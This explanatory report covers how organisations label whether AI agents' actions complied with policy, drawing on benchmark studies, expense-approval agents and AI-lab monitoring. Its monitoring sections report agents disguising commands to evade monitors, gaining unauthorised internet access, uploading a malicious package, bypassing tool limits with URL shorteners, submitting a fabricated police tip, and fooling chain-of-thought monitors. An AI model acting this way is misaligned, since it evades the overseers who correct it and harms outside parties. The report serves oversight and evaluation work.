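# Building ground truth for whether a deployed agent's action complied with policy

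## What a compliance label says about an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that read or change data, such as one that fetches an airline booking or one that cancels it. Companies use agents to serve customers, process orders and assess insurance applications, and they give each agent a policy, the written rules on what it may, must and must not do. A compliance label is a recorded verdict on whether the agent followed those rules, either in a single action or over a whole episode, meaning one request from start to finish. Organisations use these labels to count violations, compare versions of an agent, and check the automatic evaluators that handle the episodes people don't have time to read.

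*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case from a simulated airline. A customer wants to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow to be cancelled, so the agent should refuse. Instead, it calls the tool `cancel_reservation`, the database records the cancellation, and the conversation ends politely. The trace, which is the full record of the episode, contains the messages, tool calls, tool results and changes to data.

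Im scored the episode in more than one way. The episode failed against the benchmark's answer key, which specified the correct final state of the database. It passed under an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read a trace and return a verdict. The judge was given the transcript and the tool calls but not the policy, and a courteous conversation about a completed cancellation looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

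To call the judge's verdict a miss (a violation passed as compliant), one needs a label that one trusts more than the judge's. This is the reference label, which an organisation treats as correct when it scores agents or judges. It is usually called ground truth, although in practice people decide what it is, and they first have to decide which question it answers.

### Three questions about one episode

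Im had two people label 120 episodes on three separate questions: whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly, which for an illegitimate request means refusing it; whether the agent obeyed the policy; and whether it was right to change the data or leave them alone. In the cancellation case the answer to all three is no, so they are easy to mistake for one question.

An agent can comply with policy and still get the action wrong, for example when it confirms a request properly and then applies it to the wrong item. Under Im's labelling guide, both the request and the data change went wrong, but the agent obeyed the policy. That last judgement is arguably too lenient. If the policy requires the customer's consent before any change, a stricter guide would record a violation, because the customer never consented to a change to that item. The guide's choice is a convention, and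 a different organisation could choose otherwise.

The opposite case, in which an agent completes the task but breaks policy, is also common. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a simulated customer with seven flight reservations who suspects that some are mistakes. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, cancelled the two conflicting reservations and earned the benchmark's full score. But the policy barred it from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, and the agent did both in one message four times. It also remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. Sharma and colleagues' software also marked the agent down for not re-checking the bookings afterwards, but it based this on a plan that a language model predicted for the task, which is a weaker basis than a written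 rule.

| Case | Request handled correctly? | Policy obeyed? | Data change right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels a booking against the policy | No | No | No |
| Agent confirms a request, then changes the wrong item | No | Yes | No |
| Agent cancels the right bookings but breaks rules of procedure | Yes | No | Yes |

The third row applies Im's questions to Sharma and colleagues' case and counts every breach along the way. A "pass" or "fail" alone would not show which column it came from. It also would not reveal an agent that refuses nearly everything, which can do well in the middle column while being useless to customers.

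### The unit: a call, a clause or an episode

Before labelling starts, the organisation has to decide what each label applies to. The smallest practical unit is one tool call. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts "near misses", which are data-changing calls made without a lookup the policy requires first, in episodes that still ended correctly. For example, an agent changes a booking without checking the fact that determines whether the change is allowed, and the change happens to be allowed. For a standard agent design, 25.4% of the successful data-changing calls in airline episodes that ended correctly were near misses.

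A label can also cover a single policy clause. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 clauses for a simulated flight-booking service and paired each with a yes-or-no check over the full trace. Sixteen of the checks were fixed programs. The other four, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed, required a judgement about meaning. With these labels, a team can see which rule the agent broke and can catch an agent that books the right flight but skips the confirmation before payment.

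Most benchmarks label the whole episode. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a test of agents that operate websites, defined a score called Completion under the Policy:

CuP = C × 1[V = 0]

Here C is the score for completing the task, V is the number of violations in the episode, and the bracket equals 1 if V is 0 and 0 otherwise. An episode with any violations therefore gets no credit, however many there are.

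The base rate, meaning the true share of cases that are violations, depends on whether each case is a call or an episode. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 episodes and makes three data-changing calls in each. If 60 of the 3,000 calls break a rule, and those calls fall in 50 episodes, the violation rate is 2% of calls or 5% of episodes. Both figures are correct, so readers can't interpret a reported rate unless the report names the unit.

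Labels on individual calls don't always determine the label for the whole episode. Suppose an agent may refund up to $200 per claim without a manager's approval, and it pays one $450 claim as three refunds of $150. Each call looks compliant on its own, but together they exceed the limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), written with insurers' production systems in mind, uses the term in its title for workflows that pass every individual check but still violate the policy. A reviewer who labels calls therefore also has to read the whole episode once.

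A compliance label also depends on whether messages count as actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) separates what the agent did from what it told the customer about the policy. An agent can correctly refuse a refund but invent the rule it cites. Of the errors Cao and colleagues found in one model's apparently successful airline episodes, 47.8% were false statements about policy and 30.4% were disallowed actions, so labels that ignore messages would miss nearly half of those errors.

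### The criterion: every step, or the final state

In an invented episode, the policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before any charge. A customer asks what it would cost to add a checked bag. The agent adds the bag, charges $50 and reports that the bag is booked. The customer objects that they only asked about the price. The agent removes the bag, refunds the $50 and apologises, so the customer ends up with no added bag and no net charge.

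An agent that makes an unauthorised charge and later refunds it violates the policy under an every-step criterion. Cao and colleagues use this criterion, defining compliance as 1 if every action at every step satisfies the policy and 0 otherwise. The unauthorised charge makes the value 0, and the refund doesn't change it. The same episode is compliant under a final-state criterion because nothing at the end conflicts with the policy. Im's annotators adopted the final-state criterion partway through so that an agent that corrected its own error counted as compliant. This also changed the measured agreement between annotators.

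The final-state criterion suits a team that wants to know what damage remains to be repaired. It works poorly when a step cannot be undone. If the agent had cancelled a seat that another passenger then bought, the apology would not have restored the seat. If it had read out someone else's address, the database would be unchanged, and the reviewer would have to count what the customer now knows as part of the "state". The every-step criterion is more natural for judging whether an *action* complied.

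A compliance label also needs a rule for attempts, such as a forbidden call that the tool rejects with an error. *PolicyGuide* does not count blocked attempts. Sharma and colleagues grade a forbidden step by whether it succeeded, whether the agent tried it and then corrected itself, or whether something caught it beforehand. Recording the breach and the repair in separate fields takes little effort and lets an analyst compute the label under either criterion later.

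How much rides on this? No study cited here labels the same episodes under both criteria and reports the difference, but several compare reaching the right outcome with getting there properly, which is close. All of them used simulations:

- In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those 921 (28%) they broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, and 36% of its completed runs broke a rule.
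- Sharma and colleagues found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 full-score episodes (83%) from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most frequent breach by far was the combination of a message and a tool call, which rarely matters to a customer.
- Cao and colleagues classed 27–78% of reported successes as corrupt, depending on the model. Their test had six parts, including whether the agent answered every question. On the part that concerns actions and policy alone, GPT-5 complied in 84% of all airline episodes and Mistral-Large-3 in 36%. A GPT-5 judge issued these labels, and the authors' own reading of 131 corrupt airline cases upheld about 94% of them.

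Much of the spread in these figures probably comes from which rules each study counted. The 83% violation rate comes largely from message formatting and the 28% rate largely from missing permissions, so they measure different things.

### The permitted answers

Reviewers who can answer only "complied" or "violated" must choose one even when the policy supports either answer. Suppose a policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer asks to cancel in hour 23, but the conversation runs long and the agent cancels in hour 25. If the policy does not specify whether the time of the request or the time of the cancellation counts, either label is defensible, and more careful reading cannot resolve this policy ambiguity.

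In a set of 100 cases, suppose 80 are plainly compliant, 10 are plain violations and 10 are unsettled by the policy, like the late cancellation. If reviewers can answer only "compliant" or "violation", the reported violation rate can fall anywhere between 10% and 20%, depending on how they label the unsettled cases, and nobody can tell from the figure which way they went. If they can also answer "the policy does not settle this", the report shows 10 violations and 10 cases that need a clearer rule. A tired reviewer can use this third answer to avoid difficult cases, so it should come with a note of which policy wording is missing or in conflict.

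It also differs from "not applicable", which means that the question never arose in the episode, and from "unresolved", which means that the reviewers could not reach a decision, perhaps because part of the trace was missing. Im's procedure permitted both, but allowed "unresolved" only at the final meeting on disputed cases. All 120 episodes finished with a yes or a no on each question, which shows that two people agreed on an answer but not that the policy dictated it.

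### Why a deployed service has no answer key

Benchmark makers write the customer's request, the database and the policy together, so they can also write down how the database should look at the end. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for a mechanism that decides whether a run passed. Building one takes real work. In the sample Sharma and colleagues used, 93 tasks came with 1,145 hand-written criteria, about 12 per task.

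In a deployed service, nobody has worked out the right result before a customer writes in, and to work it out afterwards a person would have to handle the case again. Sharma and colleagues note that real deployments can produce thousands of traces a day. Im suggests a partial answer key, in which the organisation specifies for each type of request whether the data should change. This works for a question about a baggage allowance but less well for cancellations, which the policy permits for some bookings and forbids for others, so somebody still has to check the policy against the facts of the case.

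### The τ-bench tests

Much of the evidence about compliance labels comes from the τ-bench family of benchmarks. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024. The agent must follow a policy document while it talks with a customer played by another language model and reads and changes records in a mock database. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone.

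Each task's score depends on some combination of the final database, conditions such as "the phone has service", what the agent told the customer, whether the expected actions took place, and a written statement about the conversation. None of these checks shows in general whether the agent complied with policy. The database check catches a forbidden cancellation because the final database doesn't match the answer key, but a skipped confirmation may not affect any of the checks. Researchers studying compliance therefore have to add their own labels.

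The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the retail customer and 16% for the telecom customer, with critical error rates of 12% and 6%. Cao and colleagues found episodes in which the customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act but the benchmark recorded a success.

The answer keys had errors too. *τ³-Bench*, which Sierra dates to 18 March 2026, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the airline, retail and telecom tasks, and added voice calls and a banking service whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Sierra says leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the three older sets. Im's agents ran on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, both from April 2025, so the violation rates in that study come from agents that newer ones have since surpassed. The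 difficulty its two annotators had with the policy question depends less on the model's age.

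## Which production cases are reviewed, and what the reviewer sees

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each trace can read about 50 a day, a small fraction of what a busy agent produces. Organisations often choose those 50 by waiting for a sign that something went wrong, such as a user overriding the agent, a customer complaint, an employee's report of odd behaviour or an alert from a monitoring program. Even common violations go unreviewed if they produce no such sign.

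### Approvals, overrides and complaints

Users' own decisions are the easiest labels to collect. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, runs an agent that checks an employee's expense against the employer's policy, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. Inside Ramp, the agent handles more than 65% of approvals by itself. When a manager does decide, a natural way to score the agent would be to treat the manager's decision as the right answer.

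Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* explains why the company did not build its agent to match finance teams' decisions. These teams often approve expenses that are reasonable but not entirely within policy, so an agent that matched them could become too lenient as well. For example, if a policy caps client dinners at $75 a head, a manager may reasonably approve one at $82 even though it doesn't comply.

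Ramp's team instead built several "golden datasets", sets of expenses for which the team worked out the correct decision using only information in Ramp's system. This keeps the manager's private knowledge out of the label, so the agent is judged only on facts it could have looked up. The label can still be wrong. If the policy allows exceptions and the manager had approved the extra $7 over the phone, the expense was compliant, but a reviewer working from the system's records would reject it.

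Ramp also prioritizes ambiguous cases and treats every error that a user flags as a candidate for its tests. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on these cases is not a reliable estimate of the production error rate. An agent that fails 20% of them may fail only 1% of ordinary expenses.

Overrides become less informative as the agent gains autonomy. Ramp's agent at first only made suggestions, which a person had to accept or reject, but customers could later let it act alone. A customer can require human review of every expense above $50, for example, or only of expenses the agent flags as suspicious. Ramp itself often uses the second setting, under which the agent's wrongful approvals never reach a person who could override them.

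Complaints have the opposite bias. They tend to over-represent wrongful refusals, because a customer who is refused a valid refund has good reason to write in. They tend to under-represent refunds that the policy forbids, since the customers who receive them have no reason to complain. They can also miss privacy breaches, because someone whose address the agent read out to a stranger may never find out.

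### Staff reports and automated monitors

Employees who work alongside an agent see things that customers don't, and an automated monitor can read far more than either. In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor it runs on the coding agents its own staff use. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. It read everything the agent saw and did, including tool calls and the chain of thought (the text a model writes while working out what to do). It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. Among other behaviours, it found agents disguising commands to get past monitoring and trying to upload files to the public internet.

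According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of coding trajectories (called traces here). No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, meaning the sustained pursuit of a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams reviewed them. OpenAI sends higher-severity cases to a person within 30 minutes.

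That is fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. The figure is not a violation rate, because many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and it excludes anything the monitor missed.

OpenAI had one check on missed cases. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because employees report only what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour is easy for both people and monitors to spot. Both might miss an agent that reads a file without permission halfway through a long session that ends with working code. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each trajectory, including older models, but this helps only to the extent that the models miss different things.

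The same difficulty arises when a company checks one monitor against another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in use at Anthropic. After each response, the company's model, Claude, writes a short assessment of the conversation. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. The method targets misuse by users rather than an agent breaking its own rules, but the measurement problem is the same.

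With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

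Even a 1% false-positive rate can fill the review queue with harmless conversations. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor with that rate that catches 78% of harmful conversations would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one in 14 flagged conversations would be harmful. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases.

Some monitors intervene while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's test environments that detects when a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Whether the blocked call counts as a violation depends on the organisation's rule for attempts.

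### Searching stored transcripts

An organisation that knows what to look for can search its old traces. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

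The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the incident, because it wasn't in them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Recovering known incidents is a useful test, but four is a small sample. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in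 16. The transcripts were all internal, mostly from testing and training, and did not include those of Anthropic's customers' agents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server; submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have; worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee; and used URL shorteners to get round limits in its fetch tool, which loads web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the July and September incidents. The categories describe what Claude did and don't correspond to clauses of a written policy, so another organisation would have to decide which of its own rules each one breaks.

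Some of these actions are much easier to search for than others. A URL shortener leaves a recognisable web address in the trace, but a form that should not have been sent looks like any other successful tool call. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, recalling "someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank. A reader can tell that the tip is improper because a language model was not in the area to see anyone, but a filter for errors or blocked calls would not flag it.

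Public collections of incidents add another layer of selection. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an evaluator of AI models, includes 24 cases from public documents. It attributes 21 to Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes with its models, and three to an OpenAI blog post. Those proportions mostly reflect how much each company publishes, so they can't be used to judge whose agents misbehave more.

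### Why flagged cases cannot reveal the misses

If reviewers read only the cases that a monitor flags, they can measure how often its alerts are right but not how many violations it misses. Statisticians call this problem verification bias, a term from medical testing, where doctors often order the definitive test only for patients whose first test was positive.

In a hypothetical month, an agent handles 10,000 episodes. A monitor flags 400 of them. Reviewers read all 400 and find 240 violations. The table shows two possibilities for the 9,600 unread episodes.

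| | Flagged and reviewed | Not flagged, if misses are few | Not flagged, if misses are many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 240 | 10 | 560 |
| Compliant | 160 | 9,590 | 9,040 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

The monitor's precision, the share of flagged cases that really are violations, is 240/400 = 60% either way. If it misses few violations, its recall, the share of all violations that it flags, is 240/250 = 96%, and the base rate is 2.5%. If it misses many, its recall is 240/800 = 30%, and the base rate is 8%. The reviewers' 400 labels are identical in both scenarios, so nobody can determine from those labels which one is true.

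A team that measures only precision may also favor a change that makes the monitor miss more violations. If the team raises the monitor's threshold until it flags only 100 blatant cases, 95 of them violations, precision rises from 60% to 95%, but the monitor misses 145 violations that it used to catch.

The repair is to review a random sample of the unflagged episodes too. Say reviewers read 600 of the 9,600 and find 12 violations, or 2%. That implies about 192 violations among all the unflagged episodes, and the estimates become:

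Total violations = 240 + 0.02 × 9,600 = 432

Recall = 240 / 432 ≈ 56%

Violation rate = 432 / 10,000 ≈ 4.3%

The estimate is rough because it rests on only twelve violations. A 95% confidence interval for the 2% runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%, which puts recall between 42% and 69%. That range still rules out both columns of the table. If the 600 had contained no violations, the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the sample size) would give an upper limit of 0.5%, or 48 missed violations. Some methods narrow the range by combining a sample like this with an LLM judge's verdicts on every episode.

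To get this estimate, the team has to weight each reviewed episode by the number of episodes it represents, which is 16 for an unflagged episode (9,600/600) and 1 for a flagged one. Pooling the 1,000 reviewed episodes without weights would give 252 violations and a rate of 25%, nearly six times the estimate above.

Im used weights in this way in the airline and retail simulation. People labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes. Im sampled these by domain, by which safeguards were active, and by the pattern of disagreement among the automated evaluators, and recorded a weight for each group. A deployed service can do something similar, for example by sampling more heavily from episodes in which the agent changed data, as long as it records every episode's chance of selection and gives every group a nonzero chance.

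Random samples usually miss rare events. If one episode in 100,000 involves a serious breach, a random sample of 600 has about a 0.6% chance of including one. Anthropic would have been very unlikely to find four incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts by random sampling. Teams need targeted searches to find rare breaches and random samples to estimate how common ordinary ones are.

An estimate from a random sample also depends on accurate labels. In the example, if reviewers wrongly marked 1% of compliant episodes as violations, about six of the 12 they found would be mistakes, and the estimate of missed violations would be double the true number. When violations are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can badly distort the estimate, and many of those errors start with the information the reviewers were given.

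### What goes into the review packet

A review packet is the bundle of evidence from which a person labels a case. Im's packets contained the policy, the customer's context, the full transcript, the tool calls that changed data together with their results, and a record of whether a change had gone through. A production packet needs the same things, and some of them are harder to supply outside a simulation:

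- The policy has to be the version in force when the agent acted. Ramp's customers can edit their expense policy when they disagree with the agent's decision, which means that the disagreement itself may change the text. A reviewer who opens the current version could mark a correct rejection as an error.
- The customer's context includes the account record and any earlier contact that bears on the request. In a simulation it can include much more. Im's LLM judge received the simulated customer's reason for getting in touch and its scenario instructions, whereas a deployed service has only what the customer wrote or said.
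- The trace should give the time of each step, since a rule such as "within 24 hours of booking" depends on it. Im's simulation avoided the problem with a clock set to a single afternoon.
- Tool results and records should appear as they stood when the agent acted. By the time of review, a "pending" order may have shipped, and a lookup in the live database would make a permitted cancellation look forbidden.

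It is harder to decide whether reviewers should see the agent's chain of thought. It can show why the agent took a step, and OpenAI's monitor reads it, but it can also mislead. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read the chain of thought on its July incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitors treated that as true. Other copies of the model were much more likely to interpret the same tool results as signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them the results one at a time, without the preceding context.

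People may be harder to persuade than that monitor, but the risk is similar. A sensible precaution is to have the reviewer record a label from the actions and tool results first, then read the agent's reasoning and note any change of mind.

### Evidence that goes missing

Engineers may be tempted to shorten long traces. In some runs of Im's experiment, an automated verifier checked each change to the data before the agent made it. The verifier received a digest of the conversation containing the latest 20 messages, each cut off after 800 characters. If the digest still exceeded 6,000 characters, only the latest eight messages were kept.

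In one retail episode, the agent tried to make a legitimate change to an order. Whether the policy allowed the change depended on the order's status, which appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, just past the point where the text was cut off. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing in the conversation confirmed the order was pending. The system then blocked the change and ended the episode. In another episode, the customer had proved their identity early on, but five long tool results pushed the digest over its limit and the record of this dropped out. The verifier rejected valid cancellation and return requests because its evidence didn't show that the customer had been authenticated, and the agent gave up.

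The cut affected more tool results in retail, where 59.4% were longer than 800 characters, than in the airline, where 27.5% were. The verifier could therefore lose far more evidence in retail, and a team that tested it only on airline cases might not have noticed. Im traced the fault in these two episodes but did not measure how many other rejections it caused.

The packets for the human annotators had the same kind of fault, with tool results cut short. Im found it in an audit before labelling began, fixed it and regenerated every packet. Otherwise the two annotators might have seen the same incomplete evidence and agreed on the same wrong label. High agreement would then have hidden the fault, so it is useful to check the packets separately from the reviewers.

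The team can check that the review packet is complete by listing the facts each policy clause depends on, such as order status, authentication and the customer's consent, and confirming on a handful of cases that a reviewer can find each one. A program can compare the length of each tool result in the packet with the original to detect missing text. If privacy rules require the team to remove something, a visible marker lets the reviewer answer "unresolved" instead of assuming that the agent skipped a step.

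However, complete evidence doesn't guarantee a good verdict. Im's main LLM judge also worked from shortened transcripts, and giving it the full text changed its agreement with the human labels by at most two percentage points. Full transcripts also give human reviewers more to read. Those in Im's labelled set had a median length of nearly 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, not counting the policy.

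### What the packet leaves out

Im withheld from the annotators all the automated evaluators' verdicts, the benchmark's answer key, the model's name and which safeguards were active. The annotators also could not see the file linking each packet to its original trace. When the verifier rejected a proposed change, the system kept the rejection out of the conversation, so the annotators could not see it in the transcript either.

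Hiding the LLM judge's verdicts from reviewers matters most if their labels will be used to test that judge. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the judge on 80 of 100 cases. If the reviewer sees the verdicts first and switches to the judge's verdict on half of the other 20, measured agreement rises to 90%, although the judge is no better. A written explanation, like the one-sentence reason Claude gives in self-assessment, would probably sway reviewers more than a bare "fail".

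Blinding has limits. Im was one of the study's two annotators and did not see the verdicts on individual episodes, but had designed the study and knew what it was testing. The other annotator had no part in the design but worked at the same organisation.

A reviewer who knows that every case in the queue came from an alert knows that the monitor flagged each one, even if the packet omits the verdict. Mixing the random sample of unflagged episodes into the same queue, in the same format and in random order, removes most of that clue. A complaint is harder to hide because it may contain facts the reviewer needs, such as a customer's statement that they never agreed to a charge. The reviewer can label the trace first, then read the complaint and label the trace again, with both labels kept on file.

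## When the policy text does not settle the answer

Reviewers with complete evidence can still assign different labels when the policy supports both. In τ²-Bench's simulated airline, a customer who complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the booking may receive a certificate worth $50 per passenger. The policy lets the agent offer it "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Suppose a customer complains, decides to keep the booking as it is, and receives a certificate anyway. The agent broke the policy if "after" makes the change or cancellation a condition of the offer, but complied if "after" only describes the usual order of events.

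In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text alone. "Gap" is a more neutral term, because "loophole" suggests that someone is trying to get round the rules, which often isn't so.

### Five kinds of gap

Cao sorted policy gaps into five kinds and looked for them in τ²-Bench's airline and retail policies. Cao found no conflicting clauses, so the example of them below is invented.

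| Kind of gap | What the text leaves open | Example | Number Cao found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't mention the situation at all | Agents can't modify basic economy flights, but may they cancel the booking and make a new one? | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but not this boundary | Must a customer give a payment method if the new flight costs the same? | 6 |
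| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite answers | "Refund anything damaged in delivery" and "never refund sale items", when a sale item arrives damaged | 0 |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something the policy never defines | Agents transfer requests they can't handle to a person, but does that include requests the policy forbids? | 4 |
| Unspecified combination | Each rule is clear, but not whether an agent may apply one after the other | May a basic economy customer upgrade the cabin and then change the flights? | 3 |

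Cao found one possible case of conflicting clauses. Travel insurance covers "health or weather", but it was unclear whether that limit applies to the right to cancel or only to the refund. The only task involving this question had a wrong answer key, so Cao left it out of the count.

The categories overlap. For example, cancelling and rebooking could also count as an unspecified combination, since it joins two actions that the policy allows separately. The categories are most useful as a checklist for reading a policy before any agent has used it.

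### Gaps and wrong answer keys

When a policy has a gap, a benchmark's answer key records one of several defensible readings. This is different from an error in the key, where the expected action doesn't fit any reading of the policy. For example, the airline policy allows cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. In one task, the expected actions include cancelling reservations that meet none of these conditions.

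An agent can lose marks unfairly because the answer key is wrong or because the policy has a gap. A wrong key needs correcting, while a gap calls for clearer policy text or a scoring rule that accepts more than one answer. In a deployed service, the reference label serves as the key. If no reading of the policy supports the label, the reviewer made an error, but when only some readings support it, the policy itself may be at fault.

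People can disagree about whether an answer key contradicts the policy or the policy leaves a gap. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Its reasons for excluding the rest include ambiguous task descriptions and answer keys that contradict the policy, such as a key that issues certificates when the required preconditions are not met. Cao treats what looks like the same dispute as a gap in the policy, and considers the certificate defensible.

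The policy also allows the agent to offer a certificate but does not require it to. An agent that does not issue one complies under either reading, even if the answer key includes the certificate and the agent scores zero. The compliance label is open to dispute only when the agent issues one. A gap in the policy can make a benchmark score unreliable without affecting the compliance label, so the number of affected benchmark tasks may differ from the number of contested cases.

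### Cao's two-stage audit

Cao began the audit with the policy text, asking of each clause whether it covers the situation, whether it deals with edge cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and whether it relies on an unstated assumption. AI tools suggested possible ambiguities, and Cao made the final classifications.

In the second stage, Cao read traces from tasks that agents had failed. Cao counted a task as affected by a gap if the agent had relied on a particular clause that was ambiguous or silent, and a competent human agent could have defended the same decision. Cao excluded tasks with wrong answer keys, failures caused by the simulated customer, and procedural errors unrelated to the gap.

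Three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, attempted each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times, for 1,968 runs in all. Cao found all 17 gaps in the first stage, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The traces confirmed five of them, which affected seven airline tasks and no retail tasks. Most of the other 12 concern situations that no current task raises but that new tasks or real customers could.

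Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% of runs on the other 43 airline tasks.

| Model | Success on 7 affected tasks | Success on 43 other tasks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% | 5.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% | 5.0 |

GPT-5 lost the most, although it was the best of the three on the other tasks. Cao argues that this counts against the simpler explanation that the seven tasks are just harder, because difficulty should affect the strongest model least. Without the seven tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

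The traces show that an agent can fail a task by reading the policy too strictly. In one task, the correct outcome in the key was a $150 certificate and no change to the booking. GPT-5 concluded that it could pay only after a change, so it changed the customer's flights and then issued exactly $150. It scored zero because the final database contained a flight change that the key didn't. *SABER* (2025) found on the original τ-Bench that each additional deviation in the number of data-changing actions cut the odds of success in airline tasks by 55–92%, depending on the model.

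The 14-point difference between 37% and 51% probably overstates the effect of ambiguity. Cao confirmed gaps only on tasks with at least one failed run, so the affected group excludes any task that every model always passed, which lowers the group's average. Some of the group's failures also had causes other than ambiguity. All four of Kimi's runs on one certificate task ended early because of repeated tool errors or missing data, before the agent got to the question of compensation. Mistral twice offered a certificate because it accepted a customer's false claim to be a gold member.

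Cao also reports that results on the affected tasks varied more between repeated runs of the same model. The average variance was 0.110 against 0.068, on a scale where 0 means four identical results and 0.25 an even split. The same selection inflates this difference, since tasks that every model always passes have a variance of zero. The traces are better evidence that the gaps are real. GPT-5 told customers they could change their flights if they first upgraded from basic economy, while Kimi applied the restriction even after an upgrade, although both had the same policy wording.

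### Why the retail gaps did no harm

Under the retail policy, an agent may call the tools that exchange or modify an order only once per order. The policy doesn't specify whether a failed call counts as that one call. This ambiguity never affects a result in the simulation, because a modified order is no longer "pending" and the tools reject any further change.

The airline tools leave much more to the agent than the retail tools do. According to the airline policy, the system does not check whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation or to compensation. A booking can also be changed repeatedly. Cao counts 18 validation checks in the airline tools and 32 in the retail tools. The airline policy is also more complicated. It has 24 "if" clauses, compared with 13 in the retail policy, and many of its rules depend on one another.

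According to Cao, a gap affects results only when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce, which leaves the agent to decide. This is plausible, but two domains can't confirm it. The airline has both the more complex policy and the looser tools, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the domains may differ in other ways that matter. A better test would keep the airline policy and tighten only the tools, for example by blocking flight changes on any ticket first sold as basic economy. A second test would simplify the policy and keep the tools the same.

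Even if the explanation is right, a tool that removes the agent's choice may still produce the wrong result. Suppose a shop's software counts failed calls, and an agent enters the wrong item number on its first attempt, so the customer can no longer change the order. A reviewer would find no violation by the agent, although the shop may never have meant failed calls to count.

### Upgrading the cabin first

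The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights, but it lets any customer change cabin "without changing the flights". An agent can therefore upgrade a customer to economy and then change the flights under the rules for economy tickets. Each call complies on its own, but whether the episode complies depends on whether a basic economy ticket keeps its restriction after an upgrade, which the policy doesn't specify.

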